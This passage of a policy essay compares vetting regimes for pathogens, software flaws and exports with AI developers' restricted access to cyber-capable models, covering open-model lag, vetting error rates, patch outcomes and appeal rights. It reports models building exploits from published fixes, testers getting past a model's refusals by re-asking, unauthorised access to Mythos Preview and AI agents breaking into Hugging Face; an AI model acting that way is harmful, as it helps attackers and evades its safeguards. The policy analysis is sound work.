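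Partners must send Microsoft a report 10 days after each release on how useful the information was, and another after 30 days on which flaws their products now protect against. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that don't meet the requirements. This way, Microsoft learns whether early access is helping customers as well as whether anyone is abusing it, while the AI developers' published conditions are mostly about preventing abuse.

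### The SharePoint attacks

In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Microsoft issued a first patch in early July. Attackers started probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP partners received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*.

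Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups linked to China. The attacks compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked the information. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak, since another team could have found the same flaw independently.

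That July, Microsoft cut back early notice of flaws for partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These partners now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). Under the current rules, they get the description six hours before the fixes come out.

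In 2012, Microsoft responded to an earlier leak of MAPP data by publicly expelling the Chinese firm responsible, Hangzhou DPTech, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The 2025 limits instead apply to every firm under a certain kind of law, including those that have never leaked anything, which weakens protection for those firms' customers.

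The broader rule is still reasonable. An honest firm can't promise to keep a flaw secret if its government can legally demand the details, so its record is a poor guide to the risk. Anthropic considers the same problem when it asks whether someone could legally compel an applicant to hand over access. A leak is also hard to trace to one partner when many received the same message, and Microsoft can't take back information that a partner has passed on.

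### The regimes side by side

The table adds export licensing and the AI developers' programmes. The DNA row describes the 2024 framework, which the government has still not replaced.

| Regime | Controlled item | Who vets | Evidence | User's duties | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Listed pathogens and toxins | The FBI checks people; two federal agencies decide | Fingerprints, official records, the laboratory's confirmation of need | Secure and inspect the laboratory, report releases | Approval expires, or the agencies withdraw it |
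| DNA screening | Orders for dangerous sequences | The supplier | The sequence, the buyer's identity and purpose | Answer the supplier's questions; use screened suppliers if federally funded | The supplier refuses the order |
| Satellite licensing | Operation of imaging satellites | NOAA, with the Defense and State Departments | Ownership and technical details, comparable data on the market | Certify facts yearly; obey temporary limits in Tiers 2 and 3 | The operator disposes of or transfers the system, or the government ends the licence |
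| MAPP | Early details of software flaws | Microsoft | Products, track record, legal duty to report flaws | Keep the details secret, build protections, report results | Microsoft suspends or expels the partner |
| Export licensing | Goods, software and technology going to foreign places or people | BIS, with other departments | The item, destination, recipient and use | Follow the licence conditions, keep records | The licence expires, or BIS revokes it |
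| AI programmes | Hosted models with fewer safeguards | The developer, sometimes with the US government | Identity, employer, track record, planned work | Stay within authorised targets, protect accounts | The developer narrows or closes access |

No regime has a way to know an applicant's intentions, so each looks for an organisation that will vouch for the applicant and has something to lose. The Responsible Official at a laboratory does much the same job as the company administrator who turns on Daybreak for particular employees. Experience with pathogens suggests that whoever does this job should have defined duties and a legal obligation to report departures.

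NOAA's question about availability also applies well to AI. Anthropic asked a version of it in June when it tried Amazon's examples on other models. If Anthropic's comparison is right, blocking foreigners from using Fable 5 was like withholding a picture that anyone could buy from a foreign satellite company. OpenAI's grid of models and tiers follows a similar logic.

But two cameras are much easier to compare than two AI models. A buyer can measure the detail in a photograph, whereas two models with the same test score may perform very differently in a real intrusion. If the test is too easy, a weaker model can also appear to match a stronger one. A NOAA-style rule for AI would need tests that can distinguish between the strongest models, and AISI's set of cyber tasks is already losing that ability.

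### Samples, versions and copies

A laboratory can list its vials, and an inspector can check the list against the freezer's contents. The inventory is imperfect because bacteria multiply and someone could take a tiny amount without removing a vial. But anthrax changes little between inspections, so an approval to work with it still means roughly the same thing.

A model's name is a much less reliable label, as AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview showed. A user whom Anthropic had approved for the older version could have gained a significant new ability without applying again. Changes to the filters, or to the tools an agent can use, have the same effect. Vetting therefore has to approve users for a level of capability, and someone has to retest the model whenever that level might have changed.

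Satellite operators need approval before they change any material fact in their licence. This rule suits satellites because their cameras don't change from month to month. NOAA can take 60 days to decide on a change, and an AI developer that had to wait that long would be late with security fixes as well as new features. A workable version for AI would probably apply only to changes that pass a measured threshold.

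Stolen model weights are more like a stolen pathogen. A thief can make more copies of either without the original owner, who may not notice the theft. Hosted access avoids this problem and gives an AI developer more control than those running the older regimes have. Inspectors see a laboratory only occasionally, and Microsoft can't take back what it has told a partner about a flaw. A developer can therefore safely approve more people for a hosted model than a government could for live anthrax, as long as the developer actually monitors them.

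### When the vetter is also a competitor

The FBI doesn't sell pathogens or compete with the scientists it checks, but the Select Agent Program isn't fully independent. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme oversaw laboratories belonging to the two agencies that run it, the CDC and the Agriculture Department. The agencies dealt with this partly by having the Agriculture Department lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories.

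Commercial vetters have stronger conflicts of interest. A DNA supplier loses a sale when it refuses an order, so it has a reason to be lenient. Microsoft sells security products that compete with those of many MAPP partners, which depend on it for information. The harm to competition is limited because the early notice lasts at most five days in the standard tiers, and then everyone gets the fix.

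An AI developer can have both conflicts of interest at once, because it earns money from each customer it approves and may also compete with that customer. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, and OpenAI has its own security products. A smaller company that makes a code scanner has to apply to one of these developers for access, describe its work and wait for a decision. If the developer refuses, the company may have to use a weaker model for months while its competitor uses the best one.

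This doesn't show that either developer has turned away a rival unfairly. The developers also have good reason to do some of the vetting themselves, since they know the most about what their models can do and how people misuse them. But checking an applicant's identity and record doesn't require that knowledge, and an outside body could do it, as the FBI does for laboratories. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier already gives outsiders part of the job by including US officials in the review. Those officials don't sell code scanners, but their government buys the models and has intelligence uses for them, so applicants might reasonably prefer a more independent body.

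## Whether restricted access favours defenders

The vetting regimes for pathogens, DNA and software flaws all inconvenience many honest people in order to stop a few dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the company argues that limiting Mythos Preview to a small group gives the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage". That claim depends on four premises:

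1. Attackers have no equal substitute for the restricted model.
2. Vetting separates defenders from attackers.
3. Defenders use their lead time to fix flaws.
4. The gain outweighs the cost to those left out.

Each is a matter of degree, and a failure in one can cancel success in the others. Perfect vetting would achieve little if criminals could download an equally good model. Restricted access also has to be compared with a realistic alternative, which is usually a public model with filters, like Fable 5, rather than a model with no safeguards.

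### Substitutes for a restricted model

Open-weight models are the easiest substitute to get, because nobody vets the people who download them. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones (whose weights are private) by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index of model ability that combines many benchmarks.

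That figure measures general ability, which is a poor guide to hacking skill. A developer can train a model specifically on security exercises, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or weaken its cyber functions before release, as Tencent did with Hy4. Someone deciding whether to restrict a cyber model needs to know the lag in hacking skill.

In July, AISI tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and its simulated network attacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulations, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber skills.

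| What the test measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May) | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Overall cyber skill (Epoch AI, October) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

So the lag in cyber skill was at least as long as the general lag, and longer on most measures. But it had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. It also warns that GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the result doesn't predict how soon an open model will match those two.

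The averages don't show the large differences between skills. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of work. On ExploitBench, which here used 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

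Kimi K3 was also well behind on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, reaching step 17 on average compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also evaluated Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more reliable over long tasks than earlier open models, but recorded no verified solutions on the hardest set of problems.

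GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both on ExploitBench. The scores are Z.ai's own, but they fit the pattern in the government tests. An attacker can now download a model that finds flaws about as well as the public American ones. The best closed models are still clearly better at writing a complete exploit against hardened software such as a browser.

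Running a weaker model more times can also make up some of the difference. AISI estimates that one long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is useful to a criminal who can afford ten attempts on each of many small companies, although failed attempts on a real network may set off alarms. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

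Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, which gave defenders little time to fix vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models.

The lag is also uncertain. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost half. It adds that some tests may exaggerate the gap, because evaluators run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance. A regulator applying NOAA's availability test would get different results for different skills and would have to repeat the test every few months.

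### What vetting errors add up to

Even when attackers have no good substitute, restricting access helps only if it keeps them out. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme, 0.5% of them are hostile, and the check catches 90% of the hostile applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Hostile | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 50 | 9,950 |
| Refused | 45 | about 498 |
| Admitted | 5 | about 9,452 |

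The check reduces the share of hostile users from 1 in 200 applicants to about 1 in 1,900 approved users. But it also refuses 11 honest people for every attacker it stops, because honest applicants far outnumber hostile ones.

A stricter check might catch 98% of the attackers and refuse 20% of the honest applicants. It would admit one attacker instead of five, but refuse nearly 1,500 more honest applicants. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on what one attacker could do with the model, so a developer can reasonably use a looser check for malware analysis than for writing exploits.

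Letting people reapply helps attackers as well as honest applicants. If each application gave an attacker an independent 10% chance of getting in, seven attempts would give a 52% chance. That chance should be lower if the provider keeps a record of earlier refusals, though it could be higher if the attacker learns from them.

Real error rates are hard to measure because a developer seldom finds out that someone it refused was honest. The attackers who get through are also unlikely to be typical. A petty criminal may fail the identity check, but a foreign intelligence service can set up a real company with real employees and security work. The five attackers who get through in the example could therefore easily include the most capable of the original 50.

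### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Attackers can also get access without applying for it. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group had reportedly used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

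According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group inferred the model's location partly from information leaked from another company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

Nobody has reported any attack by this group, but the claim that it used the model harmlessly comes from a single unnamed source. The incident still shows that the number of approved organisations is an incomplete measure of who can reach a model. Anthropic had chosen only a few dozen, but employees of its suppliers could apparently reach the model too, so checking Glasswing's members more carefully would have made no difference. If the account is right, the group also kept its access for about two weeks, and monitoring did not stop it in that time.

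### What defenders did with the lead time

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, written a fix and persuaded users to install it. Restriction helps with a particular flaw only if:

time to confirm + time to fix + time to install < time until attackers can find and use it

Suppose three months pass before someone confirms a flaw, the fix takes another two weeks, and a hospital installs it two months after that, for a total of five and a half months. The hospital is protected in time if attackers are seven months behind defenders, but not if they are only four months behind.

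In its May report, Anthropic said that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Cloudflare, a partner that runs a large network carrying and protecting internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not give a total for the flaws partners had fixed, and said that publishing details before users had installed the fixes would put those users at risk.

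Mozilla has the best results for actual repairs. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the change. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes it to better models and to the company's improved methods for directing them and filtering their results. Other teams could copy those methods with a public model.

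Firefox has paid security staff and can send updates directly to its users. Much open-source software depends on volunteers, and there the results were far slower. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published what happened to the flaws that the model rated high or critical:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw | 6,202 |
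| People assessed it | 1,752 |
| They found it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the maintainers asked it to. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, counting flaws of every severity.

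Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before publication, some fixes came without a public notice, and the maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, presumably excluding those still unpatched.

By about the end of August, the 90-day explanation no longer applied to the flaws Anthropic had reported by May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even if all 421 were among the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about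 three-quarters of the 1,596 remained unpatched.

Many findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Another 18 had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which will happen more often the longer Anthropic takes to report the rest.

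In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the data fishy and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. AISI's tests show that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out long attacks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos found many flaws, but another model would have to run the same scan to show whether Mythos is better at finding them.

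Organisations repairing their own code did much better. Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to report each flaw to someone else and wait for a reply. This suggests that who owns the code matters at least as much as which model finds the flaw, though their flaws may also have been easier to fix.

OpenAI and its partners have mostly published individual successes, such as the RouterOS fixes and the 81 Firefox flaws. When OpenAI named its first partners in April, it listed companies and grants but gave no count of flaws found or fixed. That makes it hard to say whether wider access led to faster repairs.

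### When a fix helps the attacker

Once a fix is published, users need to install it before attackers work backwards from it to the flaw and exploit it. Working backwards from a fix used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them without help. It did the same with 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows.

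An open model can now do some of this work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in Firefox's source code but had not yet reached users as an update. The victim had to click only once for the exploits to work.

An attacker who starts from a published fix doesn't need to match the restricted model's ability to find the flaw. A burst of repairs by Glasswing's partners therefore protects people who update quickly but gives attackers new ways to target those who don't. After the release of GLM-5.3's smaller Flash version, the developer who blogs as jyn argued that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time and that deploying fixes was now the hard part. The published figures mostly support this, at least outside companies like Mozilla that control their own updates.

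### Who pays for the restriction

When members of a programme such as Glasswing fix widely used software such as Firefox, people outside the programme benefit too. But no member will examine the booking system that a local firm wrote for a dentist, and a small hospital with old equipment may be unable to install the fixes that exist.

Small organisations also have more updates to deal with. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing. A bank can assign staff to test and install them, but a water company with one technician has to choose which to leave for later.

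Approval wouldn't remove every obstacle for defenders, because these models need a lot of computing power. When OpenAI widened its programme in April, Axios noted that not everyone would be willing to pay for it. A small company may find a free scan of the software it uses more useful than permission to use an expensive model.

Open-source maintainers face a different burden, because they do much of the repair work that other people's access creates. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Anthropic has sent them 1,129 unchecked findings at their request, and it supports a project that helps them sort reports. Giving more security researchers access to a flaw-finding model could add to the maintainers' backlog unless some of those researchers also write fixes.

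Foreign allies' access depends partly on the US government. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 22 June leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. At the time, the US order still barred citizens of the other four countries from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Central banks in the Asia-Pacific region had raised concerns about Mythos in April, according to *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (PYMNTS, 2026). Allies' banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they benefit from shared repairs, but they can't rely on a tool that another government may withdraw overnight.

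Rival security vendors have the clearest commercial complaint. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's kingmakers because a security company's success, which had long depended on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to their models. It also pointed out that restricting access lets the two developers make money from dangerous capabilities while they consider listing on the stock market.

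The charge is right about who makes the decision, and both developers named large security companies among their first partners. It is harder to show that anyone has lost customers as a result. In June, Axios still treated as an open question whether approved users would build products that others couldn't match. A good test would compare the number of real flaws found by similar vendors with and without access.

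Defenders without restricted access also get some of the advantage. Anthropic offers qualifying customers the tools that its partners used with Mythos Preview, to help them get more from public models. Cisco, one of those partners, has published the specification for its own evaluation system. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

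### A wide programme or a small one

OpenAI argues for vetting as many defenders as possible. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company says people depend on systems run by many kinds of organisation, including non-profits and small teams with no security staff on duty at night. A programme only for the largest firms would leave these organisations dependent on whatever those firms choose to share.

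Anthropic argued for a small number of users because adequate safeguards were lacking and because a few organisations maintain software on which billions of people rely. Most of the benefit could therefore come from relatively few users. In the invented vetting example, a programme with 200 applicants and the same error rates would also admit fewer hostile users, an expected 0.1 compared with 5 for the larger programme. But each of the 200 may be an organisation with many employees and contractors, and the group that got into Mythos Preview did so when Glasswing was at its smallest.

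The patching figures support Anthropic's position for shared software. Its maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so a thousand more people searching the same code would add little. OpenAI has the better case for work that only the owner can do, such as repairing a company's private code or investigating a break-in on its network. A small group of outsiders can't do this work for everyone, and most of it doesn't require a model that writes advanced exploits.

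The argument for keeping the group of approved users small also weakens with time. Refusing a doubtful applicant may prevent an attack while the restricted model is far ahead of open models. Once an open model can do the same work, attackers no longer need to apply, so refusing an applicant such as a small hospital protects nobody.

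## To whom the programmes answer

A small hospital that an AI developer wrongly refuses can email the company's support staff, but it may never get an explanation. People often say that such a company should be accountable, and use the word loosely to mean honest, careful or open. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives it a narrower meaning that is easier to test. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to. It has three features:

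- the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
- the forum can ask questions and pass judgement;
- the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, may expose a badly run agency and leave parliament to act. But Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. An actor can take on the duty voluntarily, as a company does when it invites an audit.

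Transparency alone doesn't make a programme accountable. Anthropic publishes the requirements for each tier of its Cyber Verification Program, but a refused applicant can't ask an outside body to check whether the company applied them correctly. Accountability is also possible without much transparency, as when a judge reads a secret file and overturns a decision.

A programme can be safe without being accountable. One that refused everybody would let no attackers in, but it could still answer to nobody. Even a developer that sincerely tries to be fair can misread a document, and the applicant then needs someone with the power to correct the mistake.

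Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes giving orders in advance. When US officials help Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, they gain some control over who gets in. Their involvement doesn't give refused applicants anywhere to appeal, and it adds a second set of decision-makers who ought to answer to someone.

Bovens was writing about public bodies, whereas private companies can normally choose their customers without giving reasons. The case for expecting more of AI developers is that very few companies offer such models, and that their choices affect the security of people who never deal with them, such as the hospital's patients.

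### A developer refuses an applicant

If Anthropic rejects a five-person security firm's application for Red Team Access, the firm can only wait seven days and reapply to Anthropic. Anthropic publishes possible reasons for refusal but doesn't explain how it weighs them. An individual who fails OpenAI's check can't get an explanation from support staff.

Contract law gives the firm little help, because the firm has no agreement yet for the tier it wants. A firm that already has access from Anthropic is only slightly better off. If it lost that access for violating Anthropic's policies, it would have to challenge a judgement that the terms leave to Anthropic's sole discretion.

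Other laws still limit whom a developer can refuse. It can't refuse someone because of their race, and a competitor might bring an antitrust claim if a developer used its programme to shut out rivals. But a discrimination or antitrust claim would require much more evidence than an unexplained refusal, and a small firm would probably give up and use a weaker model.

A new application is at least quick, and it can fix a simple mistake such as a missing document. It helps much less when Anthropic has misjudged a firm, since Anthropic may judge it the same way again.

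The joint reviews for Specialized Access raise what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. A refused applicant may not know whether Anthropic or an official objected, and each could blame the other.

### The government leaves a firm off the partner list

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access. The order doesn't require anyone to give reasons to an excluded organisation, which may not even know it was considered. The GPT-5.6 preview had no public procedure for becoming an approved customer, and OpenAI did not name the approved customers.

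Because the order creates no enforceable rights, the firm would have to rely on another law. The most relevant is the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains that the act lets courts check whether agencies have acted lawfully. But a court can review only a final agency action, and only while the dispute is still live.

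Both conditions would be hard for the excluded firm to meet. If OpenAI formally chose its customers after talking to officials, the government could argue that those officials had made no final decision. The preview also lasted only weeks, so a judge might well find nothing left to put right.

Congress could question the officials, but it would first have to find out which ones to call. The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint responsibility for the framework, but two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary were also involved in the GPT-5.6 preview. The order doesn't require any of them to report to Congress on whom they selected.

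### Commerce orders a model withdrawn

When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, it was clear who had made the decision, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. He gave a reason, though Anthropic said it lacked specifics.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (Title 50 of the U.S. Code, section 4821). The Commerce Department therefore doesn't have to announce a new control in advance, invite comments or hold a formal hearing. Companies also can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court whether such a decision was reasonable.

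A company can still argue in court that an export control violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had restricted over alleged forced labour, made the second argument. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the restriction and held that such a claim succeeds only if the agency has obviously exceeded its authority. Legion's argument that using a hosted model isn't an export would probably have faced the same standard.

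BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* also allows an appeal inside the department. Anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's administrative actions has 45 days to ask the Under Secretary who heads it to reconsider. The Under Secretary can hold an informal hearing, and must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The regulation lists several kinds of decision that cannot be appealed this way, but "is informed" letters are not among them, so Anthropic could probably have appealed.

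The company might have preferred to negotiate because an appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the Under Secretary agrees, and his decision is final. In this case he would also have been reviewing a letter from his own superior, Lutnick. The order ended after 18 days, well before the deadline for filing an appeal.

Congress is the other forum. The same section of the act requires the President to tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed amendment to the export regulations. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so this requirement probably doesn't apply, even when the letter cuts off a product with hundreds of millions of potential users. The House questioned the head of BIS in July, after the order had ended. A committee can embarrass an official or start to change the law, but it can't quickly restore access to a model.

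Anthropic recovered its models faster by negotiating than it could have expected to through any formal procedure. But it had to make commitments in return, and Lutnick kept the power to restore the order. A smaller developer with less to offer the government might have had to wait much longer.

### How a refused scientist can appeal

The Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens, shows that the government can handle secret evidence and still let people challenge its decisions. Under eCFR's *Administrative review*, a laboratory has 30 days to appeal against the loss or refusal of its registration, and an individual has 180 days to appeal against a refusal of access. The Health Secretary decides the appeal, and because that decision is final agency action, the laboratory or individual can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act.

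Under the programme's legislation, published on govinfo, the government can ask the judge to read evidence privately if disclosing it could harm national security or a police investigation. If the judge decides the applicant needs to see some of it to respond, the government can remove particular details or provide a summary. The Health Secretary must also report to Congress each year on thefts, losses and releases of pathogens, and on what officials did about them.

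*Poett v. United States of America*, a 2009 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns Joseph Poett, a chemist at the Agriculture Department who applied for access in 2006. In a 1992 letter to the British ambassador, he had said he regretted his part in the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a group that raised money in America and that the US government linked to terrorism. The FBI found the letter relevant, and the programme refused him.

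The law has two grounds for refusal, and the FBI had confused them. One covers "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal convictions, whom the programme must refuse. The other covers people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of *knowing* involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, and gives officials some discretion. The FBI called Poett a restricted person but used language from the second ground, and left out the word "knowing". The omission mattered because Poett had written that he feared the money had fallen into the wrong hands, which suggests he may not have known where it was going.

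In his appeal, Poett pointed out the mistakes. The programme still upheld its decision twice, though the second time it admitted that he was not a restricted person. In September 2009, three years after the first refusal, the judge sent the case back to the Health Secretary for a better explanation, without giving Poett access or approving the refusal.

Poett's lawyer could find the missing word only because the FBI had to put its finding in writing. But three years is far too long to wait for access to an AI model. A security firm that won a similar ruling after that long would get a fresh decision about a model nobody wanted any more. Any appeal for AI users would need deadlines of days or weeks.

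| Decision | Who must give reasons | Who can review it | How fast | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses an applicant | Nobody outside the company can require them | The same developer | Anthropic accepts a new application after seven days | Access on a later attempt, or a lower tier |
| The government leaves a firm off the partner list | Nobody, under the order | Congress; a court only if another law allows it | No deadline | None under the order |
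| Commerce orders a model withdrawn | The Under Secretary, when deciding an appeal | The Under Secretary; courts on narrow grounds | 45 days to appeal, then "a reasonable time" | Reversal; a pause during the appeal only if the Under Secretary agrees |
| The Select Agent Program refuses a scientist | The Health Secretary, in enough detail for a court to check | The Health Secretary, then a federal court | 180 days to appeal; Poett waited three years for a ruling | A new decision with better reasons |

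### Criticism of the government's role

In June, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement that the Free Press Journal published from an agency report.

Part of Trahan's criticism goes too far, because vetting is always company by company. BIS decides on export licences individually, and the Select Agent Program does the same for scientists. Even a law Trahan supported would probably require someone to judge each applicant. Her point about process is much harder to answer, because the GPT-5.6 preview had no published criteria and no appeal for excluded companies.

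Outside experts objected more to the factual basis for the Fable order. The National reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with concerns about the administration's actions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

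In Bovens's terms, these experts acted as a professional forum. They could judge better than most members of Congress whether the danger was real. But Lutnick had no duty to answer them, and the only consequence they could impose was bad publicity. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he wasn't disinterested, although his finding agrees with Anthropic's tests.

The National asked the State Department whether the new restrictions undermined American efforts to build an international AI coalition. The department replied that the United States could lead in technology and protect it at the same time. In that answer, the department defended the policy but did not address the complaint of John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, that a few people were gaining control of a powerful technology without democratic accountability.

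The government's need for speed and secrecy is a better argument. Someone who learns of a jailbreak in the morning may use it that afternoon, but a hearing takes weeks to arrange. A full public explanation could also teach attackers the technique or reveal what American intelligence agencies know about them. These are good reasons to let officials act before a hearing and keep some of the evidence private.

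These are weaker reasons to rule out an independent review afterwards. The export regulations already allow the government to show classified evidence privately to a judge when a case reaches court, but companies have no general right to such a review. The pathogen legislation provides both a right to review and a way to protect secret evidence.

Anthropic has called for a statutory process, which could fill this gap. For example, Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately but require it to give written reasons within a few days and lift the suspension unless a judge approved it. Developers would still lose some sales and officials would have to spend time defending urgent decisions, but officials would also have a reason to check their evidence before sending the letter.

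A statute could give Anthropic a hearing and still leave the firms that want access to its models with no say. The export appeal rules might have this effect if officials decided that only the developer was directly affected. The partner list would need its own rules on who can apply and who can complain.

Some critics want to see the administration's existing rules before Congress writes new ones. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that government review of AI models itself needs public oversight. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports discontent among developers with less access to the White House.

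### The White House accord

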